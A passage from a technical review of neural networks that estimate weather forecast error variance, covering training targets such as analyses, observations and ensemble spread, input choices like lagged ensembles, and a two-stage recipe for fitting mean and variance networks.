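An observation made at the moment the forecast describes has played no part in the forecast, so its error is normally uncorrelated with the forecast error. The covariance term disappears, and with $\sigma_o^2$ for the variance of the observation error the network learns

$$v = \sigma_f^2 + \sigma_o^2 .$$

If the forecast error has a standard deviation of 1 hPa and the observation error 0.8 hPa, the network learns a standard deviation of 1.28 hPa, and a nominal 90% interval contains the actual pressure about 96% of the time. The learned value is right for predicting the instrument's reading but too large for predicting the actual pressure.

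If the observation error is known, a training program can allow for it by adding $\sigma_o^2$ to the predicted variance inside the loss:

$$L = \log(v + \sigma_o^2) + \frac{(y - x^d)^2}{v + \sigma_o^2},$$

where $y$ is the observation. The minimum is at $v + \sigma_o^2$ equal to the mean squared difference, so $v$ itself settles at $\sigma_f^2$. The correction depends on a good value for $\sigma_o$, which is hard to get because it includes more than the accuracy of the instrument. A barometer measures the pressure at one spot, while a forecast value stands for the average over a grid box. Assuming an observation error of 1 hPa when it is really 0.8 gives a learned variance of 1.64 − 1 = 0.64, and coverage falls to 81%.

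Training on observations also takes more data, because the squared differences scatter more widely than squared forecast errors would. In the example, a network needs about 2.7 times as many cases to estimate the forecast variance equally well. Observations are unevenly distributed, so a network meant to produce a complete map would have few or no training cases in some places.

### Why the problem fades at longer lead times

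Forecast error grows with lead time, but the error of the analysis that serves as the target stays the same size. An ideal analysis uses all the data that went into earlier forecasts, so its error is uncorrelated with its difference from any of them, and the learned variance is too small by $\sigma_a^2$ at every lead time. That amount matters less and less as the forecast error grows. With an analysis error and an observation error of 0.8 hPa each, the results are:

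| Forecast error (hPa) | Correlation with analysis error | Learned from analyses (hPa) | Coverage of 90% interval | Learned from observations (hPa) | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 68% | 1.28 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.83 | 87% | 2.15 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 3.92 | 89% | 4.08 | 91% |

Once the forecast error is a few times larger than the analysis error, the choice between the two hardly matters. Consistent with this, Sacco and colleagues found that networks trained on analyses no longer had the fault at 80 time steps, when the error in the starting state had grown until it was practically independent of the error in the target. Their test on real pressure forecasts used analyses for both training and scoring, so it could not have detected the fault, but the effect is probably small at the 72-hour lead time they used.

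The problem is most serious for forecasts of a few hours, which are also the ones used to make the next analysis. The data assimilation system that makes the analysis uses the forecast's error variance to set the weight of the new observations. If the estimated variance is too small, the system gives the observations too little weight.

### A random analysis as the target

Sacco, Pulido and colleagues (2023), in *Online machine-learning forecast uncertainty estimation for sequential data assimilation*, looked for a better target at these short lead times. They again used Lorenz '96, now with 100 variables of which only every second one was observed, and an imperfect forecast model. An ensemble of 100 members produced 100 slightly different analyses at each step. They trained networks on the difference between a single forecast and one of three targets:

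- the mean of the 100 analyses, which is the usual choice
- one of the 100 analyses, picked at random
- the true state, which is available only in a simulation

The networks also estimated how errors at neighbouring points vary together. A data assimilation system then ran for 15,000 steps with each network's estimates. The resulting analyses had a 10% larger error after training on the mean analysis than after training on the truth, and a 3.5% larger error after training on the random analysis. The network trained on the truth gave better analyses than the 100-member ensemble.

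Sacco and colleagues say it is unclear why the random analysis does better, although they note that the mean ignores the uncertainty of the true state. The variance formula gives a likely explanation. A randomly chosen analysis is the mean analysis plus a random departure, whose variance equals $\sigma_a^2$ if the ensemble is reliable. This adds $\sigma_a^2$ to the learned variance, which is the amount missing with an ideal analysis. In the earlier example, 0.36 + 0.64 gives the correct value of 1.

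They also proposed correcting the remaining error by multiplying the network's estimates by a constant, chosen for each target by trying many values. The best constant was larger for the mean analysis than for the random one, as expected if the mean leads to variances that are too small. For the random analysis it was below one, and they concluded that this target overestimates the variance. But the best constant for the network trained on the truth was also below one, at 0.85, so at least part of the reduction is probably unrelated to the target.

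A single constant does not fit everywhere, because the missing share of the variance, $\sigma_a^2/\sigma_f^2$, is larger where observations are scarce. In the experiment, training against the random analysis worked about as well as training against the truth for observed variables, and noticeably worse for unobserved ones. Sacco and colleagues attribute part of the gap to model error, which observations remove less thoroughly from unobserved variables.

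The quality of the analyses used for training also made a difference. Training on analyses from only five ensemble members gave a system as accurate as one that ran 15 members. Training on the 100-member analyses matched a system with 35 members, and training on the truth matched one with more than 300. The network did better than the five-member system that supplied its training data, probably because training averages over thousands of cases and so removes much of the sampling noise. A proposed next step is to retrain the network repeatedly on the analyses it helps to produce until the results stop improving. This could reduce noise, but it would not remove an error that the model puts into every analysis.

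### Learning from the spread of an ensemble

A *spread-trained* network learns to predict the variance among the members of an ensemble forecast, so its training requires no stand-in for the truth. The loss is usually the squared difference between the predicted variance (or standard deviation) and that of the ensemble.

The main advantage of training on the ensemble variance is that the target is much less noisy. For Gaussian errors, a variance computed from $N$ ensemble members has $1/(N-1)$ of the sampling variance of a single squared error, so one 50-member forecast gives as much information about the spread as 49 single errors from identical situations. The disadvantage is that every training case needs an ensemble forecast, although weather centres have large archives of them.

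A network trained on ensemble spread also learns the ensemble's errors, and more training data will not fix this. If the spread is 20% smaller than the actual error standard deviation, a network that reproduces it perfectly gives 90% intervals that contain 81% of outcomes. In Sacco and colleagues' Lorenz '96 experiments, the spread-trained network had the advantage when the forecast model was perfect but lost it at the longer lead times when the model was imperfect.

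A second mismatch arises when the error bar is for a single run, because the ensemble spread estimates the error of the ensemble mean. At short lead times, the single run and the ensemble mean are almost the same. At very long lead times, a single run is typically as far from the ensemble mean as any other member, so its error variance is twice that of the mean. A 90% interval based on the spread and centred on the single run would then cover the truth only about 76% of the time, even with a perfect ensemble. Correcting the forecast towards the ensemble mean first, as a mean network tends to do, avoids most of this mismatch.

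Scher and Messori's *Predicting Weather Forecast Uncertainty with Machine Learning* (2018) describes an early example of this kind of network. According to *SEEDS* (2023), a paper on generating ensemble members with machine learning, the network took a single deterministic forecast as input, and its training target was either past forecast errors or ensemble spread. Sacco and colleagues describe the output as a map of the error variance, but *SEEDS* and two other papers describe it as a single number for the whole region. The single number is probably right, because one of those papers presents its own map as the difference from the earlier work. Sacco and colleagues report that the network was less skilful than an ensemble but better than other methods that need little computation, such as linear regression.

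In that later work, *Computing the ensemble spread from deterministic weather predictions*, Brecht and Bihlo (2022) predicted the spread of ECMWF's ensemble at every point of a global half-degree grid, every six hours up to four days ahead. Their only input was the ensemble's unperturbed control forecast of the 500 hPa height. They treated the problem as translating one video into another. One network turns the sequence of forecast maps into a sequence of spread maps, while a second learns to distinguish these from real spread maps, which pushes the first to produce more realistic output. They trained on data from roughly 2010 to 2018 and tested on 2020.

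Their table of results compares the predicted spread with the spread of the actual ensemble. The structural similarity score is 1 for identical maps.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Average spread for the time of year | 51.7 | 0.72 |
| Previous day's spread | 53.2 | 0.70 |
| One network | 39.9 | 0.79 |
| Mean of five networks | 35.1 | 0.83 |

The mean of five networks had an error about a third lower than the seasonal average, so the control forecast contains information about the spread on a given day. Brecht and Bihlo did not check whether that spread matched the actual forecast errors, leaving that for later. Their network gave slightly more spread than the real ensemble, which they suggested could be an improvement because ensembles tend to have too little. However, the seasonal average was also slightly higher than the real ensemble's spread.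 A simpler explanation is that the ensemble had less spread in 2020 than in the training years, since ECMWF regularly changes its forecasting system.

### Enlarging a small ensemble

Other spread-trained networks start from a few ensemble members instead of one forecast. *Predicting Weather Uncertainty with Deep Convnets* (2019) tested both, using as few as one simulation. Members of the same group followed it with a larger study, *Deep Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (Grönquist, Yao and colleagues, 2020). To avoid changes in the forecasting system over the years, they used reforecasts, in which ECMWF runs one version of its model on dates from many past years. They trained the network on data from 1999 to 2013 and tested it on 2016 and 2017. It received three, four or five members of a ten-member ensemble and predicted the spread of all ten, 48 hours ahead.

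For temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up), the raw spread of five members differed from the ten-member spread by a root-mean-square 0.23. The network reduced this difference to 0.19, a 16.4% improvement, compared with 8.9% for a linear regression. The gain was larger with three members, from 0.35 to 0.26. But the raw spread of six members also differed by 0.19, so the network helped about as much as adding one member. Part of the remaining difference was unavoidable, because the ten-member spread is itself a noisy estimate (its typical relative error is about 24%), and no network could predict the noise contributed by the five members it did not receive.

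Grönquist and colleagues then changed the training target from the ten-member spread to the difference between ERA5 and a forecast corrected by a second network, and trained on the CRPS. ERA5 is ECMWF's reanalysis, a set of analyses for past decades that all come from one system. On the test years, the CRPS for temperature was 14.6% better than that of the raw five members and 11.0% better than that of all ten. A standard statistical correction with eight parameters improved on the five members by 5.5%. Some of the gain came from the better forecast value, since the second network's correction alone reduced the forecast error by up to 7.9%. Unlike a network trained only to copy the ten-member spread, one trained on ERA5 can learn about errors that all ten members share, as long as ERA5 does not share them too.

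The most realistic test so far used an operational-scale assimilation system. In *Data-Driven Emulation of Flow-Dependent Background-Error Variance in Variational Data Assimilation*, a technical memorandum of February 2026, Pan, Bonavita, Chrust and Hólm of ECMWF trained networks to estimate the spread of 50 ensemble members from the spread of five. The forecasts are the short ones that go into the next analysis, and training on analyses fails at that lead time. ECMWF already runs 50 perturbed assimilations to obtain this spread, which takes considerable computing.

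Each of six variables has its own small network, with fewer than 200,000 parameters. The training data cover 2023, with two analyses a day, or 730 in total. For each analysis time, the team drew 50 sets of five members from a pool of 30, with no two sets sharing more than two members. This gave 36,500 training pairs but only 730 distinct targets.

The team then ran the assimilation system for June to August 2022 with three versions of the variance: the usual one from 50 members, the raw variance from five, and the network's. With the raw five-member variance, wind and height forecasts for 12 and 24 hours ahead became significantly worse, especially in the upper troposphere and lower stratosphere. With the network's variance, most of this deterioration disappeared, and the results were close to those of the 50-member version. The comparison may understate how well the network did, because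 the team scored all the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analyses, which also served as the reference run. The 50-member forecasts therefore shared some of their errors with the target and would look slightly too good at short lead times.

The network's variance fields were smoother than the raw 50-member fields it was trained on, and closer to the filtered version that ECMWF uses. A squared-error loss favours the average of many noisy targets, which removes some of the sampling noise. For ozone, the network smoothed too much and removed real detail.

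The experiment does not yet show that five members are enough. The team replaced only the variances and took the correlations between places from the full 50 members. They also did not test what happens when the observing system changes. As they acknowledge, the training target was the ensemble's variance, not the true variance. The 2023 training data came from the older perturbation scheme, which Leutbecher and colleagues found to give too much spread in some upper-air variables. The test ran with a newer version of the forecasting system, so the network may have learned an excess of spread that ECMWF has since corrected.

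A physics-based ensemble is also no longer the best model for a network to copy. According to *Sonny-ENS* (2026), machine-learned ensembles now quantify uncertainty better than the best physics-based one. In the ensemble it studies, the spread grows where strong temperature contrasts make the atmosphere unstable, and has a spatial correlation of 0.91 with a theoretical growth rate for storms. Training on such an ensemble would probably give a network better variances, but these ensembles take so little compute to run that there is less reason to train a second network to imitate their spread.

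## Which inputs tell a network how large the error will be

Whatever its training target, a variance network can give two forecasts different variances only if their inputs differ. The simplest input is the forecast for the moment in question, and a common addition is the forecast at several lead times. This can mean earlier stages of the same run, such as the pressure maps for 0, 36 and 72 hours from a forecast started on Monday, which show how the weather develops within one forecast. It can also mean older runs valid at the same moment, such as the forecasts for Thursday started on Saturday, Sunday and Monday, which show how much the forecast for Thursday changed as new observations came in.

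The split of the forecast error into starting error and accumulated model error helps to show what these inputs can contribute. For a single variable and small errors, the model roughly multiplies the starting error by a growth factor $g$. If the two parts are independent, the error variance at lead time $l$ is

$$\sigma_l^2 = g^2\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_\delta^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the error variance of the starting state and $\sigma_\delta^2$ that of the model error. In a real atmosphere $g$ becomes a very large matrix, but the division is the same. The growth factor and the model error depend on the weather that the run passes through, so the run itself contains information about them. The error of the starting state depends on the observations and forecasts that went into the analysis, and the run shows little of that.

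### Earlier lead times of the same run

Sacco and colleagues tested the choice of lead times in 17 experiments with their simulated Lorenz '96 system and an imperfect forecast model. The aim was always to correct the forecast for step 80. The input consisted of one, two or three complete states from the same run, covering windows of 4 to 60 time steps. Some windows extended past step 80, which is possible in practice because a run can continue beyond the time of interest. For each experiment, they trained the network ten times from different random starting weights to reduce the influence of chance.

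All the inputs worked reasonably well. States from before step 80 gave smaller errors than states from after it, wide windows ending at step 80 did better than narrow ones, and three states did better than two or one. The best set was steps 20, 50 and 80, with a root-mean-square error of 2.9. For their later tests at step 80, Sacco and colleagues used steps 0, 40 and 80, a wider window than any in the 17 experiments. At step 160 they used steps 0, 80 and 160. At step 4 they used only steps 0 and 4, because a real forecasting system would have no stored output in between.

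Their explanation is that forecast errors, and model errors in particular, evolve with the system. A model error at step 30 grows or shrinks depending on the states that follow, so a network that receives some of those states can better estimate the systematic error at step 80.

In this simulation, however, the earlier states add no information in the strict sense. The forecast model is deterministic and the input contains all its variables, so the state at step 80 in principle determines every earlier state of the run. To recover them, a network would have to run the model backwards, which two hidden layers of 50 units probably couldn't learn from 7,000 training cases. The earlier states probably help by making the relevant information easier to use. In real forecasts, earlier states can add information because the input is usually a small part of the model's state. In the South Atlantic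 test, the networks received only sea level pressure at 0, 36 and 72 hours, and a pressure map for one moment doesn't show the temperature and wind higher up. Two maps at different times show whether a low is deepening, which gives some indication of both.

Sacco and colleagues scored only the corrected forecast value in their 17 experiments, so their comparison does not show which inputs give the best variance. The best inputs for the two could differ, because the mean network needs information about systematic model error, while the variance network also needs information about how fast random errors grow from the start of the run. If the forecast model were perfect, there would be little systematic error to correct at moderate lead times, but random errors would still grow faster in some cases than in others.

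With the same imperfect model, Sacco and colleagues grouped the ensemble's forecasts by value and found that, at the same forecast value, the standard deviation of the error differed clearly between cases in which the variable was rising and cases in which it was falling. In their perfect-model test, periods of rapid change also tended to have lower uncertainty. The direction and speed of change therefore contain information about the variance, and a pair of states from the same run supplies both directly. The networks in these tests all had several states as input, so the results don't show how much worse the variance estimate would be with only one.

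The study of forecast busts by Rodwell and colleagues provides similar evidence for real weather. The trough over the Rocky Mountains that preceded larger errors over Europe was present at the start of the six-day forecast, so the earliest state of the run helped to predict the size of the error at the end. The trough was also thousands of kilometres from where the error occurred. An early lead time is therefore most useful if the input map extends far enough upwind, which it may not have done in the South Atlantic test. A storm moving east at 10 metres per second covers about 2,600 km in 72 hours, so most of the weather in the western part of the region at the end of the forecast was still outside it at the beginning.

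### Older runs as a lagged ensemble

Older runs valid at the same moment form a *lagged ensemble*. According to Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, Hoffman and Kalnay introduced the technique in 1983. Its appeal is that the members cost nothing extra, since forecasters have already run them. If $x(t,t')$ is the forecast for time $t$ from a run that started at $t'$, the members are

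$$x_m = x(t,\,t'-mh),$$

where $h$ is the interval between runs. Brenowitz and colleagues used $h = 12$ hours and let $m$ go from −4 to 4, which gives nine runs whose starting times span four days. Their purpose was to compare weather models using archives of deterministic forecasts. Half of the other members started after the central run, so this version cannot produce a live forecast. A live version has to use only the newest run and older ones.

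The members are not interchangeable. In a nine-member set with a nominal lead time of five days, the newest run is a three-day forecast and the oldest is a seven-day forecast, which is usually much less accurate. The rule that an ensemble's spread should match the error of its mean assumes interchangeable members. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025), which uses the same nine-run design, warns that a ratio of spread to error close to 1 therefore loses its usual meaning. Brenowitz and colleagues weight the members equally to avoid adjustable parameters, but note that giving more weight to recent runs, as Hoffman and Kalnay did, is better at short lead times.

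The difference between two runs also measures something other than the error of the newer one. Suppose that the newest run is the best possible estimate from all the data available when it started. Its error is then uncorrelated with its difference from any older run, by the same argument as for an ideal analysis, and

$$\mathrm{E}\big[(x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{old}})^2\big] = \sigma_{\text{old}}^2 - \sigma_{\text{new}}^2 .$$

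If the older run has an error standard deviation of 2.5 hPa and the newer one 2 hPa, they typically differ by 1.5 hPa. This difference is the error that the newer observations removed, and it is smaller than the 2 hPa that remains. Any model error that the two runs share cancels in the difference. Using the raw disagreement as an error bar would therefore usually make it too narrow, but a network trained on actual errors could learn to convert the disagreement into a variance.

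Brenowitz and colleagues offer some evidence that lagged ensembles resemble ordinary ones. For five-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height, the global average CRPS of a lagged ensemble of ECMWF's deterministic runs rose and fell from day to day with that of ECMWF's operational ensemble. This does not establish that the lagged ensemble's spread predicts the error, because the CRPS also depends on the error that occurred. Both scores get worse on any day when the two systems make the same mistake, whatever their spreads.

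The relation between disagreement and error also depends on the model. Many machine-learned weather models undergo *multi-step* training, which penalises the squared error of forecasts up to several days ahead and so favours smooth forecasts that leave out unpredictable detail. Brenowitz and colleagues trained a series of models with training horizons from 6 hours to about three days. For a given accuracy of the ensemble mean, the spread of the lagged ensemble fell steadily as the horizon grew. Google's GraphCast, which was also trained this way, had less spread than the other models they compared. Successive runs of such a model may agree closely without being more accurate, so a variance network that uses older runs would need retraining whenever the forecast model changes.

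The closest test of a second forecast as a network input is in Landry, Charantonis and Monteleoni (2024), *Leveraging deterministic weather forecasts for in-situ probabilistic temperature predictions via deep learning*, which added members of a ten-member ECMWF ensemble one at a time to the input of a post-processing network for temperature one and two days ahead. The CRPS improved sharply with the second member at every lead time tested, and each further member appeared to add less. Part of the gain probably came from averaging the members' values, because a variance estimated from two members has a typical relative error of about 140% and is a poor guide on its own. An older run would probably help less than a second member at the same lead time, because it is less accurate, but it requires no extra computation.

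### Place, season and lead time

A network can also use information that does not come from the forecast model. In the best-known comparison, *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, Rasp and Lerch (2018) predicted the mean and standard deviation of temperature 48 hours ahead at 537 German weather stations, starting from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble. The basic inputs were the ensemble mean and spread of temperature. They then added other forecast variables, such as cloud cover, radiation and humidity, and each station's altitude and position. Separately, they gave the network an *embedding*, two numbers for each station that training adjusts like any other parameter. An embedding can capture local effects that altitude and position don't describe.

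The table gives the average CRPS for 2016, in °C, after training on one year and on nine years. The linear networks have no hidden layer.

| Inputs | Type of network | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2007–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble, no network | – | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Temperature only | Linear | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Plus other variables | Linear | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Plus embedding | Linear | 0.91 | 0.91 |
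| Plus both | Linear | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Plus other variables | One hidden layer | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Plus both | One hidden layer | 0.82 | 0.78 |

In the linear networks, the other variables and the embedding each improved the CRPS by about 10%, but together by only about 14%, so the information they provide partly overlaps. Extra inputs helped more when a hidden layer allowed them to interact and when there was enough data. Training on nine years of data instead of one lowered the CRPS of the full network by about 5% and hardly changed that of the linear ones. The shortage of data may be another reason why Bandy, Camporeale and colleagues, who had one year of it, gained nothing from extra inputs in their airport forecasts.

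Like the 17 experiments, these scores reflect the quality of both the forecast value and the variance estimate. The CRPS of a reliable Gaussian forecast with a constant standard deviation $\sigma$ averages $0.56\sigma$, so an input that only improves the forecast value still lowers the score in proportion to the reduction in $\sigma$. In Landry and colleagues' station test, the CRPS of the best-known version of this network was 15% lower than that of a baseline built from past errors, but its root-mean-square error was also 15% lower. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from better forecast values rather than better estimates of which days were uncertain.

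Landry and colleagues also used the average size of past errors as an input. They computed the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of past errors separately for each station, starting hour, lead time and month, and let the network adjust it:

$$\sigma = \exp(\theta_3\log\hat\sigma + \theta_4).$$

The network outputs $\theta_3$ and $\theta_4$ for each forecast. With $\theta_3 = 1$ and $\theta_4 = 0$ the result is the historical value, so the network does not have to learn from scratch that errors are larger in winter or at a particular station. To represent the season, the network receives the day of the year as a sine and a cosine, which gives 31 December and 1 January nearly the same values.

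Season matters a lot for some forecasts. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) trained ten networks for each of several lead times to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The part of the predicted variance attributed to the climate system itself reflected both the *spring predictability barrier* (the loss of skill in forecasts that pass through the northern spring) and the tendency of El Niño events to peak in winter. Predictability was lower for forecasts started from neutral conditions than for those started during El Niño or its cold counterpart, La Niña, so the date alone was not enough to predict the size of the error.

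Lead time can also be an input, which lets a single network cover all lead times. Landry and colleagues compared this with training a separate network for each of ten days. For a Gaussian forecast, the CRPS was 1.655 °C with separate networks, 1.637 °C with lead time as an input and 1.634 °C with an embedding as well, a difference of only about 1%. The shared network did better mainly at the middle lead times, and about as well as the separate networks or slightly worse at the shortest and longest. One explanation they suggest is that a one-day forecast should rely on the model and a ten-day forecast should be closer to the seasonal average, so a shared network does best in between. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) argues that a lead-time input may not fully compensate for the growth of uncertainty, and tries separate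 networks for that reason.

### Recent errors and ensemble statistics

If a model was too warm yesterday, it may be too warm today for the same reason, such as wet soil that it treats as dry. *Predicting Forecast Error for the HRRR Using LSTM Neural Networks* (Evans, Sulia and colleagues, 2026) uses this persistence to predict the errors of a US weather model with a 3 km grid, up to 18 hours ahead. The networks receive a sequence of recent forecasts and station observations, which together give the recent errors, along with terrain, time of day and season. Observations for the hours being forecast do not exist yet, so the program repeats the latest ones. Adding data from the three nearest stations improved the predictions, and further stations made a negligible difference. Missing observations made the predictions worse.

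These networks predict the error, including its sign. Subtracting a correctly predicted error from the forecast reduces the variance of the remaining error, but the experiments don't show whether recent errors also help to predict how large that remaining error will be. This is plausible, because large recent errors may be a sign of unstable weather or a poor analysis.

A network can also learn from recent errors if it is trained on recent data. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* describes training a new, smaller network for each day of 2018 on the previous 40 days. Rasp and Lerch had found no improvement from updating their network daily with the newest data, and only marginal gains from short training windows for their simpler statistical methods. They expected daily updates to be more useful in operational systems whose models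 change often.

Ensemble spread, an obvious predictor of the error variance, had little importance in Rasp and Lerch's networks. They measured importance by shuffling one input at a time in the test data and noting how much the CRPS rose. The ensemble mean temperature and station altitude mattered most, followed by variables related to sunshine. The ensemble's standard deviation for temperature had a correlation of only 0.15 with the forecast error and was about half as large as it should have been. The networks nearly doubled it, mostly by adding a roughly constant amount.

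The shuffling result is weaker evidence against ensemble spread than it seems. A shuffling test understates the importance of an input when other inputs contain similar information, and these networks also received the spread of every other forecast variable. The forecasts were for two days ahead at individual stations, where hills, valleys and other local features add errors that a coarse-grid ensemble cannot represent. Landry and colleagues found that ensemble members helped more at two days than at one, and expect the benefit to keep increasing with lead time.

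### What the inputs leave out

The inputs from a single run don't include a measure of how accurate the analysis was. The analysis can be less accurate on some days because there are fewer aircraft reports or satellite passes, or because the short forecast that goes into it was already poor. Two runs can therefore have similar pressure maps but very different starting errors.

Let $z$ stand for everything that the network receives and $h$ for everything relevant that it does not. With either the Gaussian likelihood loss or the squared-error variance loss, and an ideal mean correction based on $z$, the variance that the network learns is

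$$v(z) = \mathrm{E}\big[\sigma^2(z,h)\mid z\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big[b(z,h)\mid z\big].$$

The first term is the average error variance over all hidden cases that share the input $z$. The second is the scatter of the systematic errors $b$ across those cases. The mean network cannot remove this scatter because it does not receive $h$ either.

To see the effect of the first term, suppose the starting error has a standard deviation of 0.5 hPa on well-observed days and 1.5 hPa on poorly observed ones, and both kinds of day are equally common. The growth factor is 1 or 2, and the model error has a variance of 1 hPa². The network can infer the growth factor from the run but has no information about the observations.

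| Growth factor | Observations | True standard deviation (hPa) | Learned standard deviation (hPa) | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 1.1 | 1.5 | 97% |
| 1 | Poor | 1.8 | 1.5 | 83% |
| 2 | Good | 1.4 | 2.4 | 99.6% |
| 2 | Poor | 3.2 | 2.4 | 80% |

Average coverage is still about 90%, and it stays close to 90% for each growth factor separately. A check that sorts forecasts by the network's own estimate would therefore find almost nothing wrong. The loss appears in how much the estimate varies. If the hidden factors affect only the variance and not the bias, the variation from case to case splits into two parts:

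$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\sigma^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big[v(z)\big] + \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\sigma^2\mid z)\big].$$

The last term cannot be negative, so even a perfectly trained network produces a variance that changes less than the true one. In the example, the network reproduces only 29% of the variation. More training data would not help, because the missing 71% depends on something the input doesn't contain.

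How much this matters depends on how much of the error comes from the starting state. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, estimated that share for Aardvark Weather, which uses machine learning to forecast directly from raw observations. They added random noise to the step that turns observations into a starting state, and randomly switched off parts of the network that steps the state forward. They combined seven variations of each into a 49-member ensemble and divided its variance between the two sources. From the figures they report, the starting state accounts for about 13% of the variance at one day and 5% at ten days.

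These shares are probably too low for a good conventional model. At the time of the analysis, when only the noise in the starting state contributes, the ensemble's spread was just 60% of its error, so the method underestimates that source. Aardvark is also considerably less accurate than ECMWF's ensemble, which suggests that its model error is larger. Leutbecher and Palmer's comparison of forecasts started 12 hours apart suggested that the starting state matters much more. Whatever the true shares, a single-run network misses only the day-to-day changes in starting error, because it learns the average from past errors.

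In the Lorenz '96 tests, the standard deviation predicted by Sacco and colleagues' networks varied less over time than the ensemble's. Every variable had observations of the same quality at regular intervals, but the accuracy of the analysis still varied because errors in the preceding short forecasts had grown at different rates. The 50 ensemble members carried information about this accuracy forward because each started from a slightly different analysis, whereas the network received only a single run from the average analysis. With a perfect model, the ensemble's spread correlated better with the size of the actual errors at every lead time, so part of its extra variation reflected real changes in the size of the errors.

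In the South Atlantic test, the network's map of the standard deviation was again smoother than the ensemble's. That ensemble had only five members, so much of its extra detail may have been sampling noise, which a network averages out. A small network or limited training data can also smooth an estimate. *Development of an offline and online hybrid model* (2024) reports a similar effect in a network trained with a squared-error loss to predict corrections to ECMWF's forecasts. Its average corrections were right, but their variance across the map was too small by a factor of 1.5 to 10, depending on the variable.

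To get the missing information, the network would need an input that describes the analysis, such as its estimated error or the number of observations near each point. ECMWF's network for short forecasts already has part of this information because it starts from the spread of five members, each from a separately perturbed assimilation. For a centre that runs only one forecast, the source that needs the least extra computation is probably the difference between the newest run and the previous one, since a large change is a sign that the earlier starting state was poor.

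## Fitting the mean and the variance

Training needs a procedure for fitting two functions, one that corrects the forecast value and one that gives the variance of the remaining error. A network can learn the variance only from errors, which depend on the correction, so the order of fitting affects both functions.

### A recipe in two stages

Sacco and colleagues trained two separate networks, one after the other. Let $z_i$ be the input for past case $i$, such as the states of the run at three lead times, and $y_i$ the target, usually an analysis. The procedure below adds three safeguards to theirs: a smallest allowed variance, a sensible starting value for the variance, and errors from held-out cases.

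1. Divide the past cases, in order of time, into a training, a validation and a test set. Rescale inputs and targets to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Build the mean network $f$ with two hidden layers of 50 units, a softplus function after each hidden layer, and a linear output. Adjust its weights to minimise the average of $(y_i - f(z_i))^2$ over the training set, using 50 cases per step.
3. After every 20 passes through the training set, compute the same average on the validation set. Stop when it no longer falls, and keep the weights that gave the lowest value.
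4. Freeze $f$ and compute $e_i = y_i - f(z_i)$, preferably for cases that did not train $f$.
5. Build the variance network $g$ with the same hidden layers and the output $v_i = v_{\min} + \log(1 + \exp g(z_i))$. Start the weights of its last layer near zero, and set that layer's constant so that every $v_i$ begins close to the average of $e_i^2$.
6. Adjust only the weights of $g$ to minimise the average of $\log v_i + e_i^2/v_i$, or of $(v_i - e_i^2)^2$, with the same stopping rule.
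7. For a new forecast with input $z$, issue $f(z)$ as the corrected value and $\sqrt v$ as its error standard deviation, after converting both back to the original units.

The stopping rule, *early stopping*, ends training before the network begins to fit noise in its training cases. Two other settings have to be found by trial. The *learning rate* is the size of each adjustment, and *weight decay* shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which favours smoother functions. Sacco and colleagues found the results so sensitive to both that they tried every combination of five learning rates, from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$, and four weight decays (0, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5). They trained the network five times with each combination, 100 runs in all, and chose the combination with the lowest average validation loss. They had also tried hidden layers of 16 to 200 units before settling on 50.

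Separate networks for the mean and the variance can each have their own weight decay. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, tested this on seven public datasets. The best weight decay for the variance was typically the same as for the mean or ten times stronger, and never weaker. If there is no time for a search, they recommend making it ten times stronger, since variances usually change more smoothly than means. They also set a minimum variance of $10^{-6}$, for targets with a standard deviation of 1, and limited the size of each training update.

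An exponential output, $v = \exp a$, keeps the variance positive just as well as softplus, and it recovers much faster when the variance is far too large. With an error of 1 and $v = 100$, the slope of the likelihood loss with respect to the raw output $a$ is about 1 with an exponential and 0.01 with softplus. When the variance is far too small, both have steep slopes (about −99 at $v = 0.01$). A good starting value avoids both situations.

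### What goes wrong when both are fitted together

Sacco and colleagues acknowledge that the mean and the variance affect each other, so a joint fit would generally be appropriate. They fitted the two separately for more reliable convergence, easier interpretation and a free choice of loss. The squared-error variance loss requires separate fits. If it also trained the predicted value $\mu$, its derivative with respect to $\mu$ would be $4e(v - e^2)$, where $e = y - \mu$. Whenever the error was smaller than the predicted standard deviation, a training step would worsen the forecast by moving $\mu$ away from the outcome to bring $e^2$ closer to $v$.

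The Gaussian likelihood loss does not have this fault, because the correct mean minimises it for any variance. Its difficulty lies in how training gets there. The slope in $\mu$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_G}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{2\,(y-\mu)}{v},$$

which is the slope of the squared error divided by the predicted variance. Suppose that early in training the errors are about 0.5 hPa on easy cases and 5 hPa on hard ones, and that $v$ has adjusted to 0.25 and 25. With squared error, a hard case pulls on the weights ten times as strongly as an easy one. With the likelihood loss the slopes are 0.4 and 4, so the easy case pulls ten times as strongly. Further training reduces the easy errors, their variance shrinks, and their weight grows again, while the hard cases barely improve. The network ends up assigning a large variance to errors that it could have corrected.

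Such a network may still be reliable, since its large variances match its large errors. It would pass a coverage check, but its forecast is worse and its intervals are wider than they need to be.

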